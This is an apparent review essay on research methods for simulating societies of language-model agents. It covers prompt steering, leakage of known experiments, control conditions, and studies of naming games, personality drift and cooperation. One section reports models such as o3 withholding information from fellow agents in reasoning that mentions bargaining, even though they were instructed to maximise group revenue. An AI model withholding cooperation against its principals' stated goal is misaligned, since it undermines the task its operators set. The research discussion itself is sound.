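The simplest comparison uses an experiment on fake news by Y. Liu and colleagues (2024). They wrote in the prompt that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency". The audit team gave a false story to two of 30 agents. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, updated its memory and stated whether it believed the story. The team used six stories and ran each one three times with the instruction and three times without it. At the end, 56.1% of the agents believed the story when the prompt included the instruction, compared with 32.8% when it did not.

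Only one instruction changed, so this is good evidence that the instruction mattered. The transcripts are consistent with this, since agents that had received the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. But even without the instruction, a third of the agents still believed the story, so the instruction accounts for about 23 of the original 56 percentage points.

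The statistics reported for this comparison need a correction. The paper gives t(17) = 4.35 and P = 0.011, and these can't come from the same ordinary t test. A t value is the difference divided by its standard error, and a value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom gives a P of about 0.0004. If the reported spreads of 32.16 and 18.17 points are standard deviations, a comparison of two independent groups of 18 runs has a standard error of

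√((32.16² + 18.17²) / 18) ≈ 8.7

Dividing the difference of 23.3 points by 8.7 gives a t of about 2.7, which corresponds to a P of about 0.011 with 34 degrees of freedom. The published P therefore fits the independent-groups test described in the methods, but the published t looks like the result of a paired test. A repeat with reworded prompts has the same mismatch (t(17) = 4.48, P = 0.009). The difference is significant either way, but the percentages are safer to quote than the test result.

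X. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the telephone game with chains of 15 agents, each of which reworded a message for the next. Their prompt asked agents to do this "as accurately as possible". The audit team compared this prompt with two others, running 100 chains of each version. When the team deleted the accuracy instruction, messages drifted from their original meaning significantly faster. When it asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible, it reports no difference from the version with no accuracy instruction.

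That last finding rests on a P of 0.079, which is not evidence that the two versions are equal. The coefficient for this comparison, 0.044, is larger than the 0.011 behind the significant result, but far less precise. The experiment does show that asking for accuracy increases it. Whether the request counts as steering depends on the claim being tested. It spoils a study of how rumours change when nobody has asked for care, but a company that always tells its agents to relay messages accurately would want the original version, with the request included.

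The remaining three experiments are harder to interpret because the team changed more than one thing at a time. One tests balance theory, set out by the psychologist Fritz Heider in 1946. According to this theory and a later extension, relations among three people tend to settle into one of three patterns: all are friends, two friends share an enemy, or all are enemies. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. The audit team ran this experiment ten times from each of the 64 possible starting patterns, and 60.7% of the runs ended in balance. In the redesigned version, agents with distinct personalities chatted and then described their opinions freely, and a program classified the descriptions as positive or negative. The share of runs ending in balance fell to 34.4%. Here the reported statistic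 (z = 9.42) does match the percentages and the 640 runs per version.

The team attributes the fall to recognition, and one strong piece of evidence is that agents in the original version often cited Heider's theory by name in their reasoning. But the redesign also withheld how the other two agents felt about each other, and an agent that doesn't know its two friends are enemies has no imbalance to resolve. The team introduced its changes step by step, and the largest drop came with the step intended to prevent recognition, but that step also hid the relationships. The fall of 26 points therefore combines the effects of reduced recognition, missing information and possibly the new way of scoring opinions. A cleaner test would give agents the same facts in both versions and change only what makes the theory recognisable.

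The same difficulty affects the experiment on herding. In the original by Cho and colleagues (2025), a model read a multiple-choice question along with other agents' answers and often switched to theirs. The audit team replaced the list of answers with a short conversation in which the other agents argued for a particular option. Over 2,152 questions, the model switched less often. The reported odds ratio of 1.54 would correspond, for example, to a fall from 40% to 30%. But the regression formula in the methods has no term for the version of the experiment, so it isn't clear how the team arrived at this figure. A list of eight identical answers is also more explicit evidence than a conversation, so a sensible agent might respond to it more strongly even without recognising that it is in an experiment.

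The result of the fifth experiment survived the audit. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) had agents join a network one at a time and choose whom to connect with after seeing how many connections each member already had. A few agents ended up with a great many. Those counts were almost the only thing the agents knew about each other, so the setting seemed a clear case of giving the answer away. The audit team hid the counts and instead had each newcomer chat with every existing member, write a one-sentence impression of each and choose on that basis.

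A few agents still attracted very many connections. In both versions, the share of agents with at least *k* connections was compatible with a power law, meaning that it falls as a fixed power of *k*, with fitted exponents of 1.90 and 2.13. The evidence isn't very precise because the team used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500. The 95% interval for the difference between the exponents runs from −0.37 to 0.84. Still, the original study had broken three of the six principles, and its main finding held up. A result from a study that breaks a principle is untested, but a rerun may confirm it.

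### Which principles a claim needs

All six principles are relevant to a claim about people. A simulation of a human rumour should have varied participants who talk to each other, remember what they hear and don't know the expected outcome. Researchers should also check the result against real rumours.

Claims about AI itself need to satisfy fewer principles. The audit team explains that the first three principles concern whether a simulation resembles the situation it stands for, that minimal control and unawareness concern whether the behaviour comes from the agents, and that realism concerns the comparison. The team adds that its principles do not apply to studies that test only whether a group of machines shows some behaviour. But minimal control should still apply to those studies. "These agents befriend each other unprompted" is a claim about machines, and instructing the agents to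 be friendly would invalidate it. The team itself names unprompted social behaviour in AI as one of its two targets.

Profile and realism matter much less here. A company may well deploy eight copies of one model, and giving each copy its own personality would test a different team. Human data are necessary only if the claim compares agents with people. Whether the agents need interaction and memory depends on the behaviour being studied. An agent can conform to a majority that is only described in its prompt, but it needs interaction and memory to form a lasting bond.

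If a model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma because it recognises the game, the result still shows how the model plays that game. But the same model may not cooperate in a shared codebase, which doesn't look like a textbook problem. A claim about a social disposition therefore requires evidence from settings that the model doesn't recognise.

### The dispute over the naming game

The most detailed argument about leakage concerns the naming game, in which agents score by choosing the same name as their partner. In the main experiment of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Both partners gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", listed the agent's last five rounds and never mentioned a population. In three of the four models tested, the whole group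 was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round.

The researchers reshuffled the list of letters for every agent on every turn, so that agents couldn't agree just by picking the first item. They also reworded the prompt and replaced the letters with random strings, and the agents still reached agreement. The researchers concluded that conventions can arise among language models without central coordination.

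Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. One is that repeating a winning name is trivial for an agent. In the classic naming game, two players who match delete every other name from their inventories, and Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the experiment's code.

The original researchers defended the rule as part of an established setting, but their published data contain a better answer. They describe a prompt that listed all the names every time. In a version with two names, agents repeated a name 99.4% of the time after it succeeded. If the software had removed the alternative, that figure would have been exactly 100%. Repeating the name therefore appears to have been the model's own, very predictable output.

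The other objection is leakage, meaning that the models may already know the result from their training. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted the final convergence, though less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg argue that agents working out a convention would produce the same data as agents reproducing a result from their training, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in their title, so the experiment can't show which of the two happened.

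*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* reports that the models described two players who find a common choice and stay with it. When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. But advice for two players doesn't explain agreement among 24. If each pair kept its first successful name, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree.

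Simple arithmetic supports this reply. In the version with two names, Q and M, suppose agents follow the simplest sensible rule: repeat your name after a match, and switch to your partner's after a mismatch. Suppose also that 13 agents are about to use Q and 11 are about to use M. Nothing changes when two agents with the same name meet, and a Q agent and an M agent just swap names, so there are always 13 Qs and 11 Ms. A group following this rule therefore can't reach agreement, however long the game lasts.

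Real agents came close to this rule when they remembered only one round, since they also switched after 97.3% of failures. Agreement must therefore have come from their exceptions and, above all, from how they combined several remembered rounds. The researchers measured this for one model, in which an agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. Such asymmetries push a group towards M even though the same model showed no significant preference when tested without memory. The published literature on naming games contains nothing that would lead a model to favour M.

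The reply also cites groups that changed their convention. The researchers inserted agents that always used the rival name, and once there were enough of them, everyone else switched to it. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned their weaker name even without the inserted agents. An agent acting out the rule "keep the established convention" should not have switched in either case.

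These arguments refute the version of the leakage objection in which the agents recite a memorised ending, but not a milder version. The models may have learned from their training text how to play coordination games, including when to give in to a stubborn partner, and that skill may produce the agreement in a group. This hardly weakens a claim about AI populations, because everything a language model can do comes from its training in some way. But it is a serious problem for anyone using the agents to explain how conventions arose among people who had never read about the naming game, and neither side's data resolve it.

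### Does recognition change what agents do?

Barrie and Törnberg showed that models can identify the game when asked, but not that identifying it changed any of their moves. This gap matters far beyond this game. A student may recognise an exam question from last year and still work through it from the numbers on the page. The reply makes this point in general terms and concedes that it is difficult to test conclusively.

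*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in five kinds of economic and coordination games, over 9,115 runs. In a separate session, the study gave each model the instructions and asked whether it recognised the experiment. Recognition predicted none of the behavioural results. This counts against the assumption that a model which recognises a game must be reproducing its known result. It isn't a strong test, though, because the twelve models differ in many ways besides recognition. All of them were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may make more use of what they recognise.

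The same study also found leakage by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour earned less. In the usual ten-round prisoner's dilemma, people often defect in the last round. Bin Tareaf built a version in which cooperating always earns more, including in the last round. One model, Qwen3-32B, never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. The payoffs give no reason to defect, so the most likely explanation is a habit carried over from the standard game.

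The ultimatum game allowed a finer test. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both normally get nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf presented fixed offers from 10 to 50 points and looked for the offer at which each model began to accept.

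| Model | Response when rejecting pays 40 points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Rejects offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games, accepts from 40 | Follows the new payoffs |
| Qwen3-32B | Rejects offers up to 30, accepts 33 and 37 | Follows the limit known from people |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepts everything, even 10 | Does not respond to the payoffs |

Most of the other models fell between these patterns. An average rejection rate would have hidden these differences, because a model that rejects almost everything looks as if it is following the new payoffs. Researchers who alter payoffs should therefore choose cases where the remembered answer differs from the profitable one, which here were the offers between a third and 40.

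A flaw in the setting can look like leakage, as it did in Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game. Six models agreed on a name as early as the software could register agreement. In the five with full records, each of the first twenty pairs already matched, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first took this as a sign that the models were retrieving a convention rather than forming one. But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When each agent received its own shuffled list, those five models still settled on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They shared a preference for a particular letter, and the fixed order had helped them agree at once. The original naming-game experiment avoided this problem by shuffling the names from the start.

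### Testing the setting before the main runs

A few pilot runs can reveal both faults. The most direct test for steering is to delete sentences from the prompt. Researchers first check, for each sentence, whether the software could still run the game without it. The token study needs the rules for transferring tokens, the scoring and the reply format, but not "remember who has been good to you". If a sentence isn't needed, the researchers run a few games with it, without it and, where possible, with its opposite, as the audit team did for fake news. If the results differ greatly, they need to either include the sentence in their claim ("agents told to remember favours gave more") or remove it from the prompt.

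Names and options should also be worded neutrally, with "Agent 3" instead of "your partner" and "transfer" instead of "gift". The final question should be how the player distributes its 10 tokens, with keeping them as one of the options, rather than how much it wants to give its old partner. The order of the options should vary, since swapping two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models.

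To check whether a model recognises the experiment, researchers can use a probe, a separate session in which the model reads the instructions and is asked what it makes of them. The session has to be separate because a question about famous experiments would otherwise enter the agent's memory and could cause the recognition it is meant to detect. The probe should use the same model as the main runs. The audit team instead tested recognition with six models from 2026 and ran the balance experiment on Llama 3, an older model not among the six.

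A good probe starts with an open question, such as "What is this text for?", and only then asks about known experiments and their usual results. It also needs a comparison with unrelated text, such as instructions for a warehouse inventory. If a model names a famous experiment there too, its correct answers elsewhere are weaker evidence of recognition. The result a model predicts is more informative than the name it gives, because a model that recognises a friendship study but predicts selfish play can't be copying its own prediction when it gives tokens away.

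If the probe shows that the model recognises the setting, researchers can disguise it, for example by turning the eight agents into depots that exchange crates under the same rules and with the same numbers. They should then run the probe again, because a model can recognise the structure of a game under new words. For this reason, Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguises work and would prefer a completely new game. The probe's result also depends on which model is used. The audit team screened its redesigned prompts with GPT-4o, and a newer model might have recognised some of those that passed.

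A disguise can also affect behaviour in ways other than making the game harder to recognise. Across Bin Tareaf's games, changes to what the agents were told, such as a new persona or a moral framing, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes that only presented the same information differently. Agents may be less generous with crates than with tokens, for example, whether or not they recognise the game. If F falls in one disguised version, the researchers can't yet attribute the fall to recognition. The evidence would be much more convincing if F fell in several unrelated disguises, and only in those that defeat the probe.

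Changing the payoffs doesn't require hiding anything from the players. In the token study, the prompt could state that tokens transferred in the last round disappear instead of reaching the recipient. A player that gives to benefit its partner would then have no reason to give, while one that is acting out the story of a loyal friend may well continue.

Researchers can also deliberately mislabel the experiment. They might introduce the token study as a replication of research on curiosity about strangers, without changing the game. If the players now favour the newcomer, the label is influencing them. This alone wouldn't prove that players in the unlabelled version had recognised a friendship study, since a model may follow a label it is given without coming up with one itself. The wrong label is most useful alongside the correct label, the plain version and the disguises. All the values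 of F in the table are invented.

| Version of the token study | F if the shared past matters | F if the players act out a friendship study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Disguised, and the probe finds no recognition | About 1.8 | Near 0 |
| Correct label | About 1.8 | 1.8 or higher |
| Wrong label (curiosity about strangers) | About 1.8 | Below 0 |
| Transferred tokens disappear | Near 0 | About 1.8 |

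Barrie and Törnberg's objection applies to the plain version, which can't distinguish the two explanations. The other versions can, although real results will rarely be this clear. If F falls from 1.8 to 0.9 under every disguise, for example, both explanations may be partly right, and the researchers should report 0.9 as their estimate for unfamiliar settings. They should also choose the disguises before the main runs and report the results for all of them, because picking the most favourable one afterwards is a form of specification search.

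A more radical remedy is to use a model whose training data can't include the experiment. The audit team suggests models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, which its developers describe as a language model from 1930. Its training data should contain nothing about Heider's 1946 theory or the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from 1950, but will still include many novels and letters about friendship. Testing such a model could show whether agents favour an old partner without having been trained on descriptions of the experiment, but not whether they would do so without having learned about friendship from human writing.

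## Controls that show whether interaction made the difference

During a run, an agent not only interacts with other agents but also reads instructions, writes thousands of words, makes repeated decisions and answers the researchers' questions. Any of this can change how it behaves at the end, even in a neutrally worded game that the model doesn't recognise. To attribute a change to the other agents, researchers need a control condition, which is a version of the experiment that differs only in the factor being tested.

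A striking pattern in the group cannot replace this comparison. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern's appearance does not identify the rule that produced it. The paper recommends intervening on the suspected cause, measuring what changes, and checking that the effect holds across models and wordings.

### The comparisons and what each one tests

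| Control | What the researchers change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Agents get the same instructions and the same final test, but skip the rounds | Whether the prompt or the test produces the result by itself |
| Solo control | Each agent writes as much text and makes as many decisions, but alone | Whether a long history of its own work is enough |
| Random or rule-following partners | Simple programs replace the other agents | Whether the rules of the game are enough |
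| Scrambled messages | Agents receive messages that don't belong to their situation | Whether the content of messages matters |
| Blocked messages | Agents can act but not write to each other | Whether having a channel matters |
| Memory removed | The software deletes the record of earlier rounds | Whether the past matters |

If the behaviour persists in a control, the removed factor wasn't necessary for it. If the behaviour disappears, the factor may have been necessary, but the control may also have removed something else. This problem is extreme in the no-interaction control, which removes the partners along with all the text, decisions and rounds that came with them. Researchers who use only this control can measure the total effect of a long session with partners, but can't tell how much of that effect was due to interacting with them.

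### How much order the rules produce alone

A group can achieve an impressive result because the rules would produce it with almost any players. The classic demonstration is an economics paper, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), which replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that made random offers.

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Each seller had a private cost for each unit and each buyer a private value. With twelve traders, mostly business students, prices soon settled close to the $82 to $86 that economic theory predicted. Gode and Sunder then replaced the traders with twelve copies of a program whose strategy took one line of code. A seller asked for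 a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and did not learn. Their only restriction was that they never proposed a trade at a loss.

A market's allocative efficiency is the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders realise. It was about 99% for both the students and the random programs. Gode and Sunder suspected a software error and spent months looking for one without success. Random bids can produce high efficiency because efficiency depends on who trades, not on the price. A buyer who values a unit at $150 sometimes bids $120, but a buyer who values it at $60 never does, so the goods still tend to go to the buyers who value them most.

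Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute what the experiment shows. Gode and Sunder had counted the ban on losses as part of the market's rules. But the organisers of a market don't know what a good is worth to each buyer, so they couldn't enforce such a ban. The ban restricts how traders behave, and when Gode and Sunder lifted it, the high efficiency disappeared. Gjerstad and Shachat also show that the random traders' prices stayed volatile, with a typical standard deviation within a trading period of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people.

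The critics are right about where the restriction belongs, but the traders still reached high efficiency without memory, learning or strategy. Researchers who study language models should therefore run their game with random players before attributing the outcome to the models. They should also list every restriction on those players, because a baseline may already contain some of the behaviour it is supposed to lack.

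A random baseline would also help with interpreting the sociality index in the token study. Suppose every agent gives one token per round to an agent picked at random. Over 30 rounds, the average pair would pass about 8.6 tokens, but some pairs would pass more by chance. Each agent's index with its closest partner would be about 1.4, so the same value among language-model agents would not be evidence of a bond.

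Programs with fixed rules can also serve as a baseline. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), rule-following agents play the same sustainability game as language models. Numerical preferences for producing and attacking determine what the rule-following agents do, so researchers can trace every outcome to a known setting. The comparison with language models is only approximate, because a prompt has no equivalent number for an agent's preference for attacking.

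Random players can also test whether language-model agents differ from people only because their behaviour is less noisy. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that the agents vary less than people. When the researchers mixed random players into the population, some group patterns moved closer to the human data, but the mismatch in how players responded to their neighbours' cooperation remained. A lack of noise alone therefore can't explain that mismatch.

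### Whether messages change what the receiver does

Agents can send informative messages that no other agent uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two things that researchers often treat as one. Positive signalling means a message is related to what the sender sees or does, while positive listening means the message changes what the receiver does.

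In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of small neural networks, which were not language models, to play games whose payoffs changed at random every round. The players could exchange symbols before acting. The researchers measured how much a symbol revealed about the sender's next action, on a scale where 0 means it revealed nothing. In the smallest game the value was 0.202, so the players appeared to announce their plans.

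As a control, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training. The receivers could learn nothing from these messages, yet the value calculated from what the senders had originally written was 0.198, practically the same as before. The link between a player's message and its action came from the network design, which used the same internal layers to produce both. When the researchers gave each player two separate networks, the value fell to 0.028. Changing the messages that trained players received also had almost no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

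The same mistake is easy to make with language-model agents. One model writes both an agent's message and its action from the same prompt, so the two will often agree whether or not anybody reads the message. A transcript in which agents announce their gifts and then make them is evidence of signalling, but it doesn't show that the messages influenced other agents.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues vary the message, hold everything else fixed and compare the receiver's choices. They call the result the causal influence of communication (CIC). For messages *m* and actions *a* of the receiver,

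CIC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) × log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*m*)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of message and action. It equals the drop in uncertainty about the receiver's action once the message is known. With language models, researchers can save the receiver's prompt just before a decision, insert one message or another, and sample many answers. In an invented example, an agent gives tokens in 80% of samples after an offer of help and in 40% after a remark about the rules, and both messages are equally common. Before the message is known, the chance of a gift is 60%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. Once it is known, the average uncertainty is 0.85 bits, so the CIC is about 0.12 bits. If the agent gave equally often after both messages, the CIC would be zero.

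The result of blocking all messages is hard to interpret, because neural networks can fail on unusual input. Performance may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) repeats this warning. For a language model, an empty inbox is unusual input when the model has been told to expect messages, and so is a message with its words in random order. It is better to replace each message with one that an agent wrote in the same round of another run, which reads normally but is unrelated to the receiver's situation.

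### Thirty rounds in company and thirty rounds alone

The most useful recent example of a solo control is in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026). The researchers tested whether identical copies of one model change when they talk to each other, even in ways unrelated to the conversation. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings. The copies discussed how to divide a community grant in one scenario (Greenfield) and a budget for a workplace's transition to AI in the other (Riverton). In some conditions, each copy also received one of two private briefs, A or B, which presented the same problem with different priorities.

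| Condition | Private briefs | What happens for 30 rounds | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A for everyone | Conversations among all eight | 7 |
| C2 | A for half, B for half | Conversations within two separate groups | 8 |
| C3 | None | Conversations within two separate groups | 5 |
| C4 | A for half, B for half | Nothing | 5 |
| C5 | None | Nothing | 3 |
| C6 | A for half, B for half | Each agent works on the problem alone | 5 |

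Before and after, every agent filled in the BFI-10, a personality questionnaire for people. It has ten items, answered from 1 to 5, which yield scores for five traits such as extraversion and openness. An agent's drift *d* is the sum of the changes in the five scores, ignoring their direction:

*d* = Σ | score after − score before |

In one Riverton run, for example, an agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5, while the other traits stayed the same. Its drift was 1.5, on a scale that goes up to 20. Averaging the eight agents' drift scores gives one number per run.

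The main comparison is between C2 and C4, which had the same briefs, but C4 omitted the 30 rounds. In each round of C2, an agent wrote three messages in a six-turn conversation. In C6, the solo control, it instead wrote three private passages in which it reasoned about the budget, reconsidered, and stated its current view.

| Comparison | Greenfield (95% interval) | Riverton (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
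| Interaction against nothing (C2 − C4) | +0.917 (0.620 to 1.205) | +0.912 (0.584 to 1.255) |
| Working alone against nothing (C6 − C4) | +0.688 (0.362 to 1.013) | +0.713 (0.513 to 0.925) |
| Interaction against working alone (C2 − C6) | +0.230 (−0.028 to 0.484) | +0.200 (−0.100 to 0.514) |

The total effect of interaction in Greenfield is well supported, since all eight runs with interaction drifted more than any of the five without it. Of the 1,287 ways to divide the thirteen runs into groups of eight and five, the actual division gave the largest difference, so the reported p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. The effect is small in practical terms, at about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

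Agents that worked alone showed about three quarters of this effect (75% in Greenfield and 78% in Riverton), so most of the drift required no partner. The remaining difference, which interaction might explain, is about 0.2 points in each scenario, and both intervals include zero. They also include values near 0.5, more than half of the total effect, so the data don't show that partners make no difference. Combining the published run averages from both scenarios gives a difference of 0.215 with a standard error of about 0.11. This is weak evidence that interaction contributes, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

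The solo control isn't a perfect match either. Zheng and colleagues matched the number of model calls across conditions, but they hadn't saved the length of the texts in C2, so agents in one condition may have written more. Agents in conversation also read three messages by someone else per round, while solo agents read only their own work. But solo agents were instructed to look at the problem from another angle, which may have increased their drift and made the part due to interaction look smaller. A tighter control would show each agent messages recorded in another run, so that the agent reads as much text by others as it would in a conversation, but from a partner that can't respond.

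The questionnaire used a setting that makes a model's answers vary at random. Drift measures the size of a change regardless of its direction, so random variation adds to it, and agents in C4 drifted by about 0.7 points with nothing happening in between. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off, drift in C4 fell to exactly zero, and the difference between C2 and C4 grew to +1.227 and +1.094. This rules out random answers as the cause of that difference. However, the researchers didn't repeat the questionnaire this way for C6, so the check can't separate the effect of conversation from that of solitary work.

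They also switched off the part of the software that condensed conversations into structured notes. The drift remained, although with three runs per condition the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. The agents still had verbatim excerpts of their conversations, so this tested only one form of memory. A full test would delete every trace of the conversations from the prompt, which would return the agent to its starting state.

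The estimated size of the effect also depends considerably on the baseline. Agents with neither a brief nor conversation (C5) drifted more than agents with only a brief (C4), by 0.425 points in Greenfield and 0.267 in Riverton. Measured against C5, the effect in Greenfield is +0.492, about half the headline figure. C4 is the better baseline because it uses the same briefs as C2, and C5 had only three runs.

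### A shift is different from dependence

The paper's title makes a claim about independence, which differs from drift. Agents in a run are dependent if they resemble each other more than they resemble agents from other runs. Eight people who each read the same book alone may all change their minds and still be independent readers. So an average shift, even one caused by conversation, doesn't establish dependence.

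The intraclass correlation directly measures whether agents from the same run are more alike than agents from different runs. It is 0 when they are not, and 1 when all agents within a run are the same. For the amount of drift, it was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton among agents that had talked (C2), and 0.129 and 0.043 among agents that had never met (C4). The correlation was close to zero with interaction and somewhat higher without it, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. According to the paper, treating agents as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. That figure comes from Greenfield's C4, where agents never interacted, and it may well be due to chance because there were only five runs.

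The agents' wording gives better evidence of mutual influence. Every five rounds, the researchers asked agents for their beliefs about the budget and compared the wording of their answers. In Greenfield, the extra overlap between members of the same group rose from 0.059 to 0.087 in C2, but stayed flat in the solo control (0.026 to 0.024). Agents that talk to each other pick up each other's vocabulary. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and it covers the topic under discussion rather than the questionnaire.

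The paper's advice to count each interacting group as one observation is still sound. The design lets agents in a run influence each other, so the run is the right unit of analysis even when a particular measure shows no correlation. The experiment also supports the claim that a long session changes this model's answers to unrelated questions. It doesn't establish that the social part of the session caused the change, or that the drift made agents in a run more alike. Tests on other models don't settle this because they had no solo control. The total effect in those tests varied widely, from +3.167 for Qwen3-VL-32B in Greenfield to −0.042 for DeepSeek-V3 in Riverton, though both figures come from only three runs per condition.

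### Unwilling or unable to help

When agents fail to cooperate, it is similarly hard to identify the cause. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each holds some of 100 pieces of information and has two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. A sender keeps its own copy of any piece it sends, and all agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

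The researchers first ran the game with a program that asks for everything it needs, sends everything requested and submits tasks immediately. This baseline completed 204 tasks. They then automated either the requests or the answers. With automatic requests, agents only had to send pieces and submit tasks, so a poor result should point to unwillingness. With automatic answers, agents only had to ask and submit, so a poor result should point to incompetence. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the baseline.

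| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did well when the software asked on its behalf and poorly when it had to ask for itself, so its problem was asking. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently, but the method doesn't depend on which model is tested.

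Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini were mainly unwilling to share, but the results for o3-mini and GPT-5 mini don't quite fit. If unwillingness were their only problem, automatic requests should have left them no worse off, yet o3-mini fell from 50.4% to 17.2% and GPT-5 mini from 38.6% to 18.6%. The automation must have caused some new difficulty. In the ordinary game, o3-mini's agents submitted 95% of the tasks they were able to submit. With automatic requests they submitted only 61%, although submitting doesn't involve sharing. Perhaps the many extra requests in the prompt distracted them.

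Other evidence of withholding differs between the three models. The researchers found talk of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of passages in o3's written reasoning, 8.1% in GPT-5 mini's and 0.1% in o3-mini's. When they paid a small bonus for each piece sent, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks, while o3-mini improved by only 20%. GPT-5 mini gained more from a plain list of steps (99%) than from the bonus (75%), which suggests that it was partly unsure what to do. The evidence of withholding is therefore good for o3, mixed for GPT-5 mini and weak for o3-mini.

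In the published design, all ten agents run on the same model, and one agent's mistakes hold up the others. A cleaner test would place a single language-model agent among nine copies of the rule-following program. The copies would ask correctly and always answer, so any remaining failure to send or submit would be the language-model agent's own.

### The controls for the token study

In the token study, a player gives its long-standing partner 1.8 more of its last 10 tokens than it gives an equally generous newcomer (this margin, F, is an invented figure). The controls vary what happens in the 30 rounds before that choice.

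| Version | What changes | What an F of about 1.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | The software skips the rounds and calls one of two unknown agents the partner | Names, order or wording produce the preference |
| Solo control | The player divides its tokens among seven numbered accounts, then chooses between its most-used account and a new one | A habit of paying the same recipient is enough |
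| Random partners | Seven programs give random amounts to random players | A lucky streak of gifts is enough |
| Swapped messages | Gifts stay the same, but messages come from another run | The content of the messages doesn't matter |
| Memory removed | The software deletes the shared rounds before the final choice | The preference doesn't come from the shared past |
| Equal contact | An agent that the player met equally often, without any exchange, replaces the newcomer | Exchange matters, beyond familiarity |

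In the solo control, the player should write as much text about its accounts as it would have written to other agents, and read reports as long as the messages it would have received. Researchers should record the length of every text so they can check the match afterwards. None of these versions shows whether it matters that the partner is an AI rather than a person. Testing that requires a separate comparison.

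The equal contact version addresses the possibility, overlooked in the original design, that a language model favours a name simply because it appears often in the text. After 30 rounds, the partner's name has appeared in the player's prompt dozens of times and the newcomer's hardly at all. This version adds a ninth agent that is present whenever the partner is, and the prompt mentions it as often and at the same length. The ninth agent gives the same amounts in the same rounds as the partner, but to another group, and the rules prevent it from exchanging tokens or messages with the player.

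Suppose F is 1.8 against the newcomer but 0.6 against this familiar agent (both numbers are invented). Familiarity would then account for two thirds of the preference. The remaining 0.6 is below the 1-token minimum the researchers had set, and if its whole interval were also below 1, the claim of friendship would fail.

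## Controls that show whether it matters who the partner is

If the preference for an old partner in the token study persisted under every control described so far, the shared rounds would be its likely cause. This still wouldn't establish loyalty among AI agents, because a player might favour a person, or a simple bookkeeping program, just as much after the same 30 rounds. To test claims about loyalty, friendship or group feeling, researchers need an identity swap, a control that changes who the partner is or how the prompt describes the partner and keeps everything else the same.

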